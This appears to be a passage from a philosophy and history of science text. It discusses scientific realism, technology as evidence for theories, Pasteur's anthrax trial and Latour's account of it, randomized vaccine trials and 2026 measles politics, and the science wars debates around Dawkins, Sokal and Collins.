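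Some realists have tried to avoid choosing a starting figure. Stathis Psillos argued in 2009 that scientists are cautious judges, so we should trust them when they endorse a theory. Dyck replies that caution only lowers the rate of false successes. If one theory in 1,000 is true and 1 per cent of the false ones succeed, a successful theory still has only about a 9 per cent chance of being true.

In 2017 Leah Henderson made the better point that scientists test theories that already look promising, and a larger share of these should be true than of all possible theories. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann then showed in 2018 that realists need not know this share. If the success rate of all tested theories is more than twice that of the false ones, a successful theory is more likely true than not. The first calculation above fails this condition, with an overall rate of 5.95 per cent and a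 rate of 5 per cent for false theories. The second easily meets it, with rates of 1.1 and 0.1 per cent.

To use this result, historians would have to count failed theories as well as successful ones, but textbooks mention few of the failures. Dyck adds that a false theory good enough to be worth testing is more likely to succeed than a false theory picked at random. The no-miracles argument therefore can't show that most successful theories are true. It works best for one theory at a time, when scientists can say how unlikely a false rival would have been to pass the same tests.

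### What technology adds

Often only a trained physicist can judge whether a prediction has come true, but a mine owner needs no theory of heat to see whether a steam pump has drained his mine. Technology therefore provides evidence of success that depends much less on the judgement of a scientific community. But that evidence may not support the theory that scientists use to explain the machine.

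The philosopher David Miller (2007), in *Putting Science to Work*, argued that engineers use scientific laws to rule out designs, not to derive them. A typical law has the form "whenever *A* happens, *C* follows". An engineer knows the result she wants, *C*, and is looking for an *A* that she can bring about. She can use the law to infer *C* from *A*, but not *A* from *C*, so she has to guess a design. She can then use the law to criticise the design, and discard it without building it if the law implies an unacceptable result. For example, she can use the conservation of energy to reject a design for a perpetual motion machine, but she can't use it to work out how to build an engine.

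Miller supports this with cases in which leading scientists failed to see what their own theories made possible. Kelvin and Lord Rayleigh contributed to the theory of fluids but did not believe in heavier-than-air flight. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine".

Some technologies also came before the theories that explain them. People brewed beer for thousands of years without any chemistry. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built a steam engine that was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot explained what limits the efficiency of such engines. The historian George Basalla, whom Miller cites, thinks Newcomen could have learned very little from the small laboratory apparatus that the French scientist Denis Papin had used to demonstrate the principle. Pasteur's vaccines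 worked although his theory of immunity was mistaken, and aeroplanes flew before engineers agreed on how a wing produces lift.

Miller is right that no rule of logic leads from a goal to a design, but he underrates how often engineers can calculate part of one. He concedes that they can for a pendulum. Its period is 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length and *g* here is the acceleration due to gravity, so a clockmaker who wants a period of two seconds can calculate that the pendulum must be 99.4 centimetres long. Engineers solve equations for lengths, voltages and thicknesses every day, though Miller considers such cases untypical.

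Satellite navigation is a more striking example. According to relativity, a clock in a navigation satellite should gain about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, long enough for light to travel about 11 kilometres. When the United States launched a test satellite in 1977, some of the people involved doubted that the effect was real, so the engineers built in a correction that they could switch on later. They left it off for about 20 days, and the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion. The theory had predicted 446.5, a number that nobody had found by trial and error.

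A working machine supports a theory only to the extent that the theory contributed something the designers did not already know from experience. Newcomen's engine is not evidence for any theory of heat that he did not use. But if a later theory explains why the engine wastes so much fuel and correctly predicts how to waste less, the improved engine supports that theory.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking drew a different lesson from technology in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He had doubts about theories but was confident that electrons exist. A physicist told him about an experiment in which the team changed the charge on a small ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons, their positively charged counterparts. "If you can spray them," Hacking wrote, "then they are real." Philosophers call his view entity realism.

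His main example was a machine at Stanford that fired electrons at a target. The physicists shone polarised laser light on a crystal to release electrons that mostly spun the same way, and they could reverse the direction of spin. In 1978 they found that electrons with one spin scattered more often than those with the other, by about one part in 10,000, which revealed an asymmetry in the weak nuclear force. They were using electrons as tools to study that force, and were no longer testing whether electrons exist. They relied on a few facts about charge and spin that physicists with quite different theories of the electron could accept.

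The argument has since become stronger. Gabrielse and Venanzoni describe keeping one electron in a trap for months and watching it jump between its two lowest energy levels. But manipulation alone cannot be enough to show that something exists. Priestley believed he was filling a vessel with phlogiston, and steam engineers believed they were moving caloric from the boiler to the condenser. Hacking could answer that they had no detailed control over either, whereas the Stanford team designed their machine around particular properties of electrons. This is a real difference, but someone who believes that electrons have a certain charge and spin already believes part of a theory about them. Entity realism is therefore a kind of selective realism, with a good method for choosing which parts of a theory to believe.

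### Which claims are safe?

The philosopher Peter Vickers has tried to pick the parts in another way. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) he argued that some scientific claims, such as that the Sun is a star and that smoking causes cancer, are so secure that scientists will never have to give them up. Non-specialists cannot assess all the evidence for such claims, so he proposed a test they can use. A claim is safe if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists accept it as established fact and they belong to a large, international and diverse community that has examined it thoroughly.

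Applying the test requires finding out what scientists think. In June 2023 Vickers and about 30 other philosophers and social scientists asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether they agreed with a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 answers, which showed that such surveys are feasible.

Vickers treats agreement among scientists as evidence that a claim is true, not as what makes it true. This distinguishes his test from an appeal to the authority of the community, though Agassi might have seen it as another one. A large majority among competing scientists from different countries would be hard to explain unless the evidence were very strong. The test is weaker where scientists share a bias or have all learned the same interpretation from their teachers. For decades most physicists believed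 that quantum mechanics had refuted determinism, and a survey in 1950 might well have found agreement close to 95 per cent. Vickers regards fundamental physics as especially open to underdetermination, and is more cautious about it than about the rest of science.

The electron shows which parts of a theory physicists might revise and which they might keep. Gabrielse's group is preparing a new measurement of *g*/2 and aims to make it ten times more precise. The conflict over α was still unresolved in August 2026. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) includes a plan to measure α with strontium and ytterbium, by a method different enough from the earlier ones to help locate the error. If the caesium value is right, the gap between theory and measurement will be almost four times the uncertainty, and physicists may have to add a new particle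 to their theory. They would still have no reason to doubt that electrons exist, carry a charge and behave like magnets.

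## Vaccination: Pasteur's trials and Latour's account of them, 1881 to the present

Physicists used a detailed theory to calculate the electron's magnetism, but the first vaccine worked decades before anyone knew what caused smallpox, the disease it prevented. Smallpox killed up to a third of its victims, and people in English dairy country believed that cowpox, a mild disease they caught from cows, protected them from it. In May 1796 Edward Jenner, a country doctor in the west of England, took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of James Phipps, his gardener's eight-year-old son. In July he put matter from a smallpox sore into the boy's arm, and the boy stayed well.

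Doctors had long inoculated healthy people with smallpox, because this usually caused a milder case than natural infection did. Jenner therefore knew how an unprotected child would normally react to inoculation. He published his results in 1798, and within a few years doctors were vaccinating people on several continents. He thought cowpox began as a disease of horses' heels, and he knew nothing of viruses, which scientists discovered in the 1890s. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that vaccination had rid the world of smallpox.

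Jenner's success limits what a realist can infer from the no-miracles argument. It supports the claim he relied on, that cowpox prevents smallpox, but it does not support any theory of how cowpox does this. The beliefs of Jenner's society do not easily explain his success either, since his vaccine protected children from a virus that nobody knew existed.

### Pouilly-le-Fort

Anthrax can kill a sheep within days. In 1876 the German doctor Robert Koch traced the life cycle of the bacterium that causes it, and the French chemist Louis Pasteur then looked for a way to weaken the bacterium. His published method was to grow it in contact with air at 42 to 43 °C. According to AnimalResearch.info, the cultures were harmless to guinea pigs after 12 days but still killed mice, and after four weeks even mice survived them. The survivors were immune to anthrax. Pasteur could therefore give an animal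 a very weak culture first and a stronger one later.

In the spring of 1881 Hippolyte Rossignol, a vet who had mocked the new enthusiasm for microbes, arranged a public test on his farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, south-east of Paris. Pasteur vaccinated 25 animals (24 sheep and a goat) on 5 May and again on 17 May, and left another 25 unvaccinated. On 31 May he injected all 50 with virulent anthrax.

In *Compte rendu sommaire des expériences faites à Pouilly-le-Fort* (1881), Pasteur explains that he injected vaccinated and unvaccinated animals alternately to make the experiments "more comparable". If he had finished one group before starting the other, a sceptic could have said that the culture had changed in the meantime. He also told everyone to come back on 2 June, so he could not wait for a convenient moment to show the result.

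When the crowd returned, 22 of the unvaccinated animals were dead and the other three were dying. All 25 vaccinated animals looked healthy.

There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 animals out of 50. If the vaccine did nothing, 25 of the 50 animals were going to die anyway, and chance had decided which 25 Pasteur vaccinated, the probability that all the deaths would fall in the other group was therefore about one in 126 trillion. Pasteur did not use a modern random draw, but it is hard to think of a difference between two groups of ordinary sheep that could have produced the same result. Everyone present knew which animals had received the vaccine, which would be a serious flaw in a trial that measured how ill patients felt but matters much less when the outcome is whether a sheep dies.

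### What the notebooks revealed

Pasteur told his family in 1878 never to show anyone his notebooks. His grandson gave 144 of them to the French national library in 1964, according to the London Review of Books' review of Gerald Geison's *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur*. Geison, an American historian, studied the notebooks for years and argued in the book, published in 1995, that Pasteur had misled the public about Pouilly-le-Fort.

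Pasteur's published accounts suggest that he weakened the bacteria with oxygen from the air. According to another review, *Gerald L. Geison, The Private Science of Louis Pasteur*, the notebooks record that he used a vaccine treated with an antiseptic, potassium bichromate. A rival, the vet Jean-Joseph Henri Toussaint, had already tried to make an anthrax vaccine with chemicals, and Geison thought Pasteur did not want to share the credit. Times Higher Education's *The legend of Pasteur turns sour* adds that Pasteur never quite said he had used oxygen but did everything to encourage the idea.

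The molecular biologist Max Perutz defended Pasteur that year in the *New York Review of Books*, and thought Geison had treated him unfairly. In Pasteur's favour, bichromate is itself an oxidising agent, so he may have seen the two methods as versions of one idea. Also, according to Gavi's *Scrutiny or public spectacle*, Toussaint never got consistent results from his own vaccine. Neither point excuses Pasteur for hiding his method, since other scientists needed to know how he had made the vaccine to repeat the test.

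The sheep survived because of the vaccine they were given, whatever Pasteur told the audience about it. Since he kept his method secret, the audience credited the success to a vaccine weakened with oxygen, when he had used bichromate.

Pasteur was also wrong about why the animals became immune. He thought that a first infection used up some nutrient the microbe needed, so the microbe could not grow there again. He thought this because when he grew chicken cholera microbes in broth, filtered them out and added new ones, the new ones did not grow. But in 1886 the Americans Daniel Salmon and Theobald Smith made pigeons immune with dead bacteria, which do not use up nutrients. In 1890 Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato protected animals from tetanus by injecting blood serum from an immune animal. The serum could not have transferred immunity if immunity were the lack of a nutrient. It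 contained what scientists later called antibodies, proteins that attach to a microbe or its poison.

The trial therefore supports only the two claims its success depended on: that a bacterium causes anthrax and that a weakened form of it can protect sheep.

### Latour's network

Within months of the trial, farmers in France and abroad wanted more vaccine than Pasteur could supply, according to Cassier's *L'invention et la diffusion du vaccin charbonneux*. By 1894, according to Gavi, 3.4 million animals had been vaccinated. The French philosopher and anthropologist Bruno Latour wanted to explain how Pasteur's laboratory had come to matter so much to France. His book on the subject appeared in French in 1984 and in English, as *The Pasteurization of France*, in 1988. Kuukkanen notes that it covers far more history than Latour's earlier *Laboratory Life*, which is about a single Californian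 laboratory.

Latour started from Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, in which generals take the credit for battles that thousands of other people decide. He thought historians had similarly given Pasteur the credit for the work of many allies. The most important were the hygienists, reformers who had been trying for decades to make French cities healthier. They blamed disease on bad water, crowding, dirt, poor food and much else, so they had to fight everything at once until the microbe gave them a specific target. Latour read their journals and found that they took up Pasteur's ideas eagerly, sometimes before he had much evidence. Ordinary doctors were slower, since a healthier population might need them less. They accepted Pasteur's ideas in 1894, when they got a diphtheria serum they could give to patients themselves.

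Farmers and vets were allies too, but Pasteur first had to persuade them that his laboratory could solve their problem. Latour described how he did it in several steps:

1. Pasteur's team went to farms and learned from vets where and when anthrax struck.
2. They took the bacterium to Paris and grew it by itself, which made it visible and let them make it stronger or weaker.
3. They infected laboratory animals at will, producing in a few days the outbreaks that farmers waited for and feared.
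4. They went back to a farm and repeated the result in front of witnesses.

Latour thought the last step worked only because Pasteur had made the farm at Pouilly-le-Fort enough like his laboratory. Somebody had to mark the animals, keep the two groups apart, use clean needles, inject the right dose on the right day, and write down what happened. Latour compared a scientific fact to a train, which can go a long way but only where there are rails.

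Later events support this useful observation. In 1881 Pasteur promised that his vaccines would keep their strength and travel any distance. A year later he admitted that they had weakened in practice and caused accidents. In March 1882 vets in Turin infected vaccinated and unvaccinated sheep with blood from a sheep that had died of anthrax, and all the sheep died. Pasteur replied that the carcass had been more than a day old and that a second microbe had got into the blood. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine of 2020 also needed special conditions for transport, since the first batches had to travel at about −70 °C.

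But Latour's metaphor doesn't explain why some conditions matter and others do not. The vaccine failed if it got too warm, while a vet's dislike of Pasteur did not make it fail. To find out which conditions a vaccine needs, people have to vary them and see what happens to the animals.

Latour counted the microbes themselves among Pasteur's allies. He used "actor" for anything that makes a difference to what happens, human or not, and his approach became known as actor-network theory. He therefore rejected explanation by society as firmly as any realist. He thought French society in 1880 could not explain the success of microbiology, because microbes were already part of that society. They determined whose milk was safe to sell and which armies reached the battlefield, and Pasteur's work changed French society further. In 2000 Latour argued, paradoxically, that if a social explanation of natural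 science succeeds, "then it fails", and the rest of social science fails with it. If sociologism means treating social facts as fundamental, Latour cannot be guilty of it, because he treated nothing as fundamental.

Latour's general theory has a different weakness. He said that a scientific claim wins when it has enough strong allies, but he could measure their strength only by seeing who won. The historian John Schuster (1989) called the approach "vacuous, tautological and Whiggish", where "Whiggish" means treating the past as progress towards the winners. Schuster thought historians could use it only by mixing in ideas they already had. His criticism seems too harsh for what Latour said about the farm, which was specific enough for others to check, but it is fair for the general theory. For example, saying that Pasteur's microbes "made a stronger network" than Toussaint's only repeats that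 they won, without explaining why they were better allies.

### Bloor against Latour

Latour thought his approach completed what David Bloor had begun with the symmetry principle. Bloor explained true and false beliefs in the same way, but Latour accused him of still treating society and nature differently, because he used society to explain beliefs about nature. Latour wanted to explain society and nature together, as results of the same work.

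Bloor answered in "Anti-Latour", published with Latour's reply in March 1999. He mainly complained that Latour had confused nature with people's beliefs about nature. The strong programme had never tried to explain microbes by society, only to explain why people describe microbes as they do. Bloor thought that once Latour dropped the distinction between things and beliefs about them, he could no longer say anything clear about either.

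In his reply, *For Bloor and Beyond* (1998), Latour acknowledged his debt to Bloor but rejected Bloor's definition of the social. He also objected that things play almost no part in Bloor's explanations. Latour thought that in Bloor's account of the dispute between Millikan and Ehrenhaft, electrons existed but made no difference to what anyone said.

The trial at Pouilly-le-Fort helps clarify the disagreement between Bloor and Latour because it leaves two things to explain: why the vaccinated sheep lived, and why the spectators came to believe in the vaccine. Bloor is right that these differ, since the sheep would have lived even if nobody had watched. But Latour is right that the second explanation must include what happened to the sheep. Some spectators doubted Pasteur despite his fame and other reasons to trust him, and they changed their minds when they saw 22 carcasses among the unvaccinated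 animals and none among the vaccinated. Bloor's own theory, in which experience and existing beliefs jointly cause new ones, allows a sociologist to say this, but his argument about Millikan and Ehrenhaft conflicts with it.

Explaining why the sheep lived requires a theory of immunity, and neither Bloor nor Latour offers an alternative to the biologists' theory. Bloor does not add to the biologists' explanation or claim to, though Latour does contribute something about needles, dates and record-keeping.

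Latour's account is hard to defend when applied to the past. In 1976 scientists examined the mummy of the pharaoh Ramses II, who died around 1213 BC, and Latour later discussed a report that Ramses had died of tuberculosis. He argued in 1998 that this was as anachronistic as saying Ramses died of machine-gun fire, because the tuberculosis bacillus had no real existence before Koch discovered it in 1882. If Latour meant only that nobody in ancient Egypt could have described the disease in this way, he was right. But researchers have since found DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in Egyptian mummies, so the bacteria, unlike machine guns, existed in ancient Egypt. Latour's claim is even harder to reconcile with Jenner's vaccination of James Phipps, which protected him from something that existed before anyone had built the network Latour thought it needed.

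By 2004 Latour was worried about how other people used such arguments. The blog post *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011) recounts that he asked whether he had been wrong to help invent science studies, because conspiracy theorists were using its methods against climate science. He thought critics had aimed at the wrong target. His remark about Ramses is the kind that people could misuse, though his worry does not refute anything he had said about Pasteur.

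### Testing vaccines on people

People, unlike sheep, usually know whether they have been vaccinated, and this can affect the result. Those who feel safe may go to more parties, while those who feel unprotected may worry about every cough, and their doctors may be quicker to diagnose the disease. People who choose to be vaccinated also differ from those who refuse.

The 1954 American trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine used two designs. In some areas, the organisers offered the vaccine to children in the second year of school and compared them with children a year above and below. In other areas, they randomly assigned volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a **placebo**, an injection that looks the same but contains no vaccine. Neither the families nor the doctors who diagnosed polio knew which injection each child had received.

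| Children in the placebo areas | Polio cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | 28 |
| Placebo | 71 |
| Parents refused to take part | 46 |

Neither of the last two groups received the vaccine, yet children in the placebo group caught polio much more often than children whose parents had refused. Richer parents were more likely to volunteer their children, and richer children were at greater risk. Poorer children tended to be exposed to the virus as babies, while antibodies from their mothers still protected them, and so became immune. A researcher who compared vaccinated children with those whose parents had refused would have concluded that the vaccine prevented 1 − 28/46, or 39 per cent, of cases. The correct comparison, with the placebo group, gives 1 − 28/71, or 61 per cent. Social class distorted the first figure. The random draw removed this distortion, and researchers did not need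 to know about it in advance.

The Pfizer–BioNTech trial of 2020 used the same method on more than 43,000 people. Chance decided who received two doses of the vaccine against COVID-19 and who received salt water. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who assessed them knew which. The researchers then counted people who had symptoms and a positive test at least a week after the second dose:

| | People | Cases | Risk |
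|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 18,198 | 8 | 0.044% |
| Placebo | 18,325 | 162 | 0.884% |

Efficacy is the proportion of cases that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with vaccine ÷ risk with placebo) = 1 − 0.044/0.884 = 95%.

If the vaccine had done nothing, each of the 170 cases would have been about equally likely to fall in either group. The probability of getting eight or fewer heads in 170 coin tosses is about one in 10³⁸.

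The blinding was imperfect. After the first dose, 83 per cent of younger people in the vaccine group had a sore arm, compared with 14 per cent in the placebo group, so many volunteers could guess what they had received. Their guesses might have changed how they behaved or whether they reported a mild cough. But a sore arm appears within a day or so, while the numbers of cases in the two groups stayed close together for about 12 days after the first dose before separating. That delay is roughly how long the body takes to build up antibodies, and it is much harder to explain by volunteers' guesses about what they had received.

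Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, also objected that the company had recorded suspected COVID-19 without a positive test in 1,594 people in the vaccine group and 1,816 in the placebo group. If they all had the disease, the vaccine's efficacy would be only 19 per cent. But colds and flu cause the same symptoms, and a COVID-19 vaccine does not prevent colds. Adding similar numbers of colds to both groups would make any vaccine look less effective. For the 19 per cent figure to be right, nearly all of these people would have to have had COVID-19 without testing positive.

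The 95 per cent figure applies to a few months of 2020. Protection against infection later faded, and new variants partly evaded it. A survey of opinion would not have revealed these changes in the virus and in people's immunity.

### Politics and measles

Politics has a large effect on which vaccines exist. The American government paid for much of the rush to make COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In August 2025, its health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. If one of those projects would have produced a better vaccine, people may now have to wait for it.

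It also affects what officials recommend. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a comparison of American childhood vaccination with that of other rich countries. HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) reports that the acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted the results on 5 January 2026. CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to 'realign' childhood vaccine recommendations* reports that the change cut the number of recommended vaccines from 17 to 11 and that the American Academy of Pediatrics criticised it. The academy and others had sued, and in March a judge blocked the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026).

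Trump responded with further orders. The second, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), issued on 10 August, recommended vaccinating all children against 11 diseases and replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with three separate injections once these are available in the United States. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) judged that the order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, partly because states increasingly make their own recommendations. According to Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the government was still asking an appeals court in October to let the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rebuild the official vaccine committee.

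Two countries can agree on how well a vaccine works and still recommend it differently, because the disease is more common in one or because they weigh the drawbacks differently. So a change in recommendations need not involve a mistake about the evidence. Separate measles, mumps and rubella injections are harder to defend this way. The August order cites no trial showing that they protect children better than the combined vaccine, and spacing out the injections would leave children unprotected against some of the diseases for longer.

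Politics and culture affect who gets vaccinated, too. Parkinson (2026), in *Measles Update*, reports that MMR coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2 per cent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 per cent in 2025–2026. That looks like a small drop, but measles spreads so easily that it matters. In a population with no immunity, one patient infects between 12 and 18 others on the usual estimates. Take the lower figure, and use the CDC's estimate that two doses are 97 per cent effective. If everyone had the coverage of the earlier kindergartners, one patient would infect on average

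12 × (1 − 0.952 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9

other people, and an outbreak would die out. With the later coverage the number rises to about 1.2, and it would grow. Real populations do not mix this evenly, and unvaccinated people often live near one another, which makes outbreaks likelier than the average suggests.

The United States had recorded 6,943 measles cases in 2026 by 3 December, compared with 2,289 in 2025. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports that this was the highest annual total since 1991, and that one outbreak, mostly within a close-knit community, had reached 24 states. In November the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the country's status as free of continuous measles transmission. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day, and that PAHO urged every community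 to keep coverage of both vaccine doses at 95 per cent or more.

This also has causes older than the orders of 2026. An expert quoted in HealthDay's *Measles Cases Set 35-Year U.S. Record With Months to Go in 2026* (2026) concluded from the many teenagers and adults among the patients that some communities had been vaccinating too few children for years.

Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the share of patients who were unvaccinated or whose status was unknown as about 97 per cent. People often quote such figures as evidence of how well the vaccine works, but they depend heavily on how many people have had it. Suppose measles reaches every pupil in a school of 1,000, and that it infects 90 per cent of those without protection and 2.7 per cent of those with two doses:

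| Pupils vaccinated | Cases among the vaccinated | Cases among the rest | Vaccinated share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 26 | 45 | 36% |
| 800 | 22 | 180 | 11% |

Parents' decisions change both the total number of cases, from 71 to about 202, and the share of patients who are vaccinated. A vaccinated pupil who is exposed to the virus has the same 2.7 per cent risk in both schools, but she is safer in the first because in real life she is less likely to be exposed there. A baby too young for the vaccine is also safer there, because its protection depends entirely on other people.

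The death rate among patients also depends partly on society. PAHO (2026) counted 29 measles deaths in the Americas in 2025, 22 of them among indigenous people. Mexico had 24 deaths in 6,428 cases, and Canada had two in 5,436, about a tenth of Mexico's rate. Differences in nutrition and medical care may explain much of the gap, though Mexico may also have missed more of its mild cases.

Even the number of measles deaths depends partly on a convention. For 2026, the CDC lists 12, while American states count at least 15. Parkinson reports that officials are working on a standard definition of a measles-associated death, which may raise or lower the official total without any change in who has died.

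## Does a flying aeroplane refute relativism? The science wars and studies of technology, 1984 to 2001

In the mid-1990s the argument about sociology and science became a public quarrel known as the science wars. Scientists complained that sociologists and literary critics were treating physics as one story among many, and they often answered by pointing to technology. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the most famous version in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* of 30 September 1994. "Show me a cultural relativist at 30,000 feet," he wrote, "and I will show you a hypocrite." Cooper (1999) records in *The Fear of Unreason* that Dawkins also asked why anyone who calls aerodynamics a social construct would fly in a Boeing and not on a magic carpet. Dawkins (2000) repeated the remark in *Hall of Mirrors* and justified it by saying that passengers arrive because a lot of scientifically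 trained engineers "got their sums right".

### The argument in full

Hypocrisy is a fault in a person, and hypocrites can be right. A doctor who smokes may still be correct about lung cancer. To count against relativism, the remark has to become an argument about aircraft:

1. Aircraft carry people safely on almost every flight, whatever the passengers believe.
2. They do so because engineers used the theory of aerodynamics to design them.
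3. The designs would not work so reliably unless the theory were roughly true.
4. The theory is therefore roughly true for everyone, including people whose culture rejects it.

This is the no-miracles argument, made with an airliner instead of the electron. It is a stronger objection to some kinds of relativism than to others.

The aeroplane argument is strongest against relativism about truth. If the statement "this aircraft will reach Lisbon" could be true only for a community, it could be true for one passenger and false for a passenger from another community in the next seat, yet both reach Lisbon. A relativist can retreat to the weaker claim that only standards are relative. On this view, everyone agrees that the aircraft arrived, but only some cultures count its arrival as a reason to believe in aerodynamics. Barnes and Bloor's 1982 denial of universal norms was a claim about standards,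 so the aeroplane does not refute it, though people in every culture have a reason to prefer machines that stay in the air.

A flying aeroplane does not refute methodological relativism. A sociologist can believe aerodynamics is true, and rely on it when she flies, yet set aside its truth while she studies how engineers came to accept it.

The argument also does not refute the claim that theories are social products. An aircraft is a social product too, designed and built by thousands of people under laws and contracts, and it still flies. Dawkins's remark only works against the view that a theory's social origin makes it no better than any other theory.

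### Sokal's hoax

Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, thought that many writers moved between these different claims without distinguishing them. In spring 1996 the American cultural studies journal *Social Text* published his article on quantum gravity, in which he declared that scientific knowledge reflects the ideology of the culture that produced it. Three weeks later he revealed that the article was a parody.

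Sokal (1997), in *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, rejected the view of some of his supporters that he had discredited a whole field. He argued that publication showed only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty by publishing, without consulting a physicist, an article on physics that they admitted they could not understand. He thought a mainstream journal in the sociology of science would almost certainly have turned it down. He considered the article's contents more important, because its silliest passages were genuine quotations from well-known intellectuals.

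Sokal conceded to the sociologists that politics and money affect which problems scientists study, and that the attitudes of a period partly limit which theories they can conceive and how they choose between them. Forman could have agreed with all of this. Sokal objected to wording that has two readings, one true but dull and the other exciting but false. "The social construction of facts", for example, could mean that people reach their beliefs about the stars together, or that people made the stars. He also objected that Barnes and Bloor had defined knowledge as any collectively accepted belief, which leaves them without a word for the difference between knowledge and shared error.

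He made his own argument from technology, writing that nuclear weapons are dangerous only because the nuclear physics behind them is true to a very high degree of approximation. In one respect this is a better example than the Boeing, because the designers did not arrive at a working uranium bomb by building several that failed. Physicists tested the plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, but the Americans dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later without having tested a complete one. Its designers relied on calculations and on laboratory measurements of how neutrons split uranium.

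### How much physics should a sociologist know?

Bricmont, who wrote a book with Sokal, brought the criticism to *Physics World* in December 1997, and Collins replied there the following April. They disagreed about whether evidence belongs in the explanation of a belief, and also about who is qualified to write the explanation. Bricmont argued that physicists sometimes accept an idea because it is fashionable and sometimes because the evidence is good, and that nobody can tell which without knowing the physics in detail. He thought that at least some sociologists wanted to avoid learning it.

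Collins agreed that sociologists should learn as much of the science as they can, and said he had once given up a study of amorphous semiconductors after 13 interviews because he could not follow the theory. But he thought Bricmont was asking sociologists to judge a scientific dispute correctly before studying it. Dayton Miller was an expert on measuring the Earth's motion through the ether, and he got it wrong. To judge that dispute correctly in advance, a sociologist would need to know more than Miller did, which Collins called absurd.

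He gave a recent example. In 1989 a group of physicists reported that gravitational wave detectors of the kind Weber had built had responded two years earlier to an exploding star, supernova 1987A. On the accepted theory, such strong signals would have required 2,400 times the mass of the Sun to turn into gravitational waves. The group agreed that this was incredible but published in case something odd was going on. *Physical Review* had refused their paper, and it later printed a criticism of the paper but refused their reply. Collins thought that siding with the majority would mean claiming to be a better physicist than the people he was studying. He preferred to ask how this pattern of publication came about and whom it influenced.

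That question is worth asking, and a historian interested only in evidence might have missed it. But the star that exploded had only about 20 times the mass of the Sun, so the reported signals would have required more than 100 times the energy the whole star contained. Everyone in the dispute could do this calculation in 1989, so Collins could give it as a reason why most physicists disbelieved the result without using any knowledge they lacked. Bricmont's demand is reasonable if sociologists only have to understand such evidence, not settle the dispute.

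Bricmont and Collins both made concessions. Bricmont had begun by quoting Collins and Pinch's claim, in *The Golem* (1993), that scientists at the research front cannot settle their disagreements through better experiments or clearer thinking. Collins reported that the new edition would say "deep disagreements", which allows that experiments settle many other disagreements. Bricmont admitted that physicists exaggerate how well they have confirmed their theories, and that the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics contains much confusion. In 2001 Collins and the chemist Jay Labinger published *The One Culture?*, in which sociologists and scientists, including Sokal and Bricmont, commented on each other's essays.

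### What passengers know and what designers know

Collins returned to Dawkins's remark in his 2014 article on symmetry. He granted that passengers at 30,000 feet can see directly that a Boeing is better than a cargo cult's model aeroplane. (Members of some religious movements in Melanesia built imitation aircraft and airstrips in the hope of attracting goods.) But he argued that passengers can't learn from this whether aeronautical theory is true, since they know only what other people have told them about it. Similarly, Collins knew that diving off his kitchen table onto the tiles would hurt, but this did not establish Newton's physics or medical science.

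He is right about passengers, but designers have to predict how a machine will behave before anyone has built it. In January 1995 Boeing's engineers took a complete 777 that would never fly and pulled its wings upwards until they broke. They had designed the wings to hold 150 per cent of the greatest load they expected in service, and the wings broke at 154 per cent. A much stronger wing would have been too heavy to be profitable, so they had needed to come close to 150 per cent without falling below it. When Airbus carried out the same test on its A380 in 2006, the wing broke at 145 per cent and the company had to strengthen it.

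Both teams' calculations came within a few per cent for wings of a size and shape that nobody had broken before. The simplest explanation is that the engineers' theory of how metal structures bend and break is about right. The public's trust in engineering does not explain this accuracy. But the tests support only the claims the engineers used in their calculations, which concern the stiffness and strength of panels and include little about the atoms inside them.

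### What it means for a machine to work

Dawkins took it as given that aircraft work, and used this to explain why people should believe the theory. Ten years earlier, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) had refused to take it as given. Michael Mulkay, another sociologist, had worried that effective technology might seem to exempt science from sociological explanation. One of his answers was that engineers can build useful machines on false theories. Pinch and Bijker objected that this left the success of the machines unexplained. They proposed to apply the symmetry principle to technology. They argued that a historian should explain successful and failed machines in the same way, and should not say that a machine caught on because it worked, since its success "is precisely what needs to be explained".

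Pinch and Bijker complained that historians mostly studied successful technologies. In 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*, only nine articles were about failed innovations. Histories of plastics, for instance, often began with the wonderful properties of Bakelite, the first fully synthetic plastic. But for about ten years after Leo Baekeland published the process in 1909, hardly anyone saw it as a marvel. Then the First World War ended, and large stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, came onto the market. Bakelite became cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker wondered whether it would have become so prominent without those stocks.

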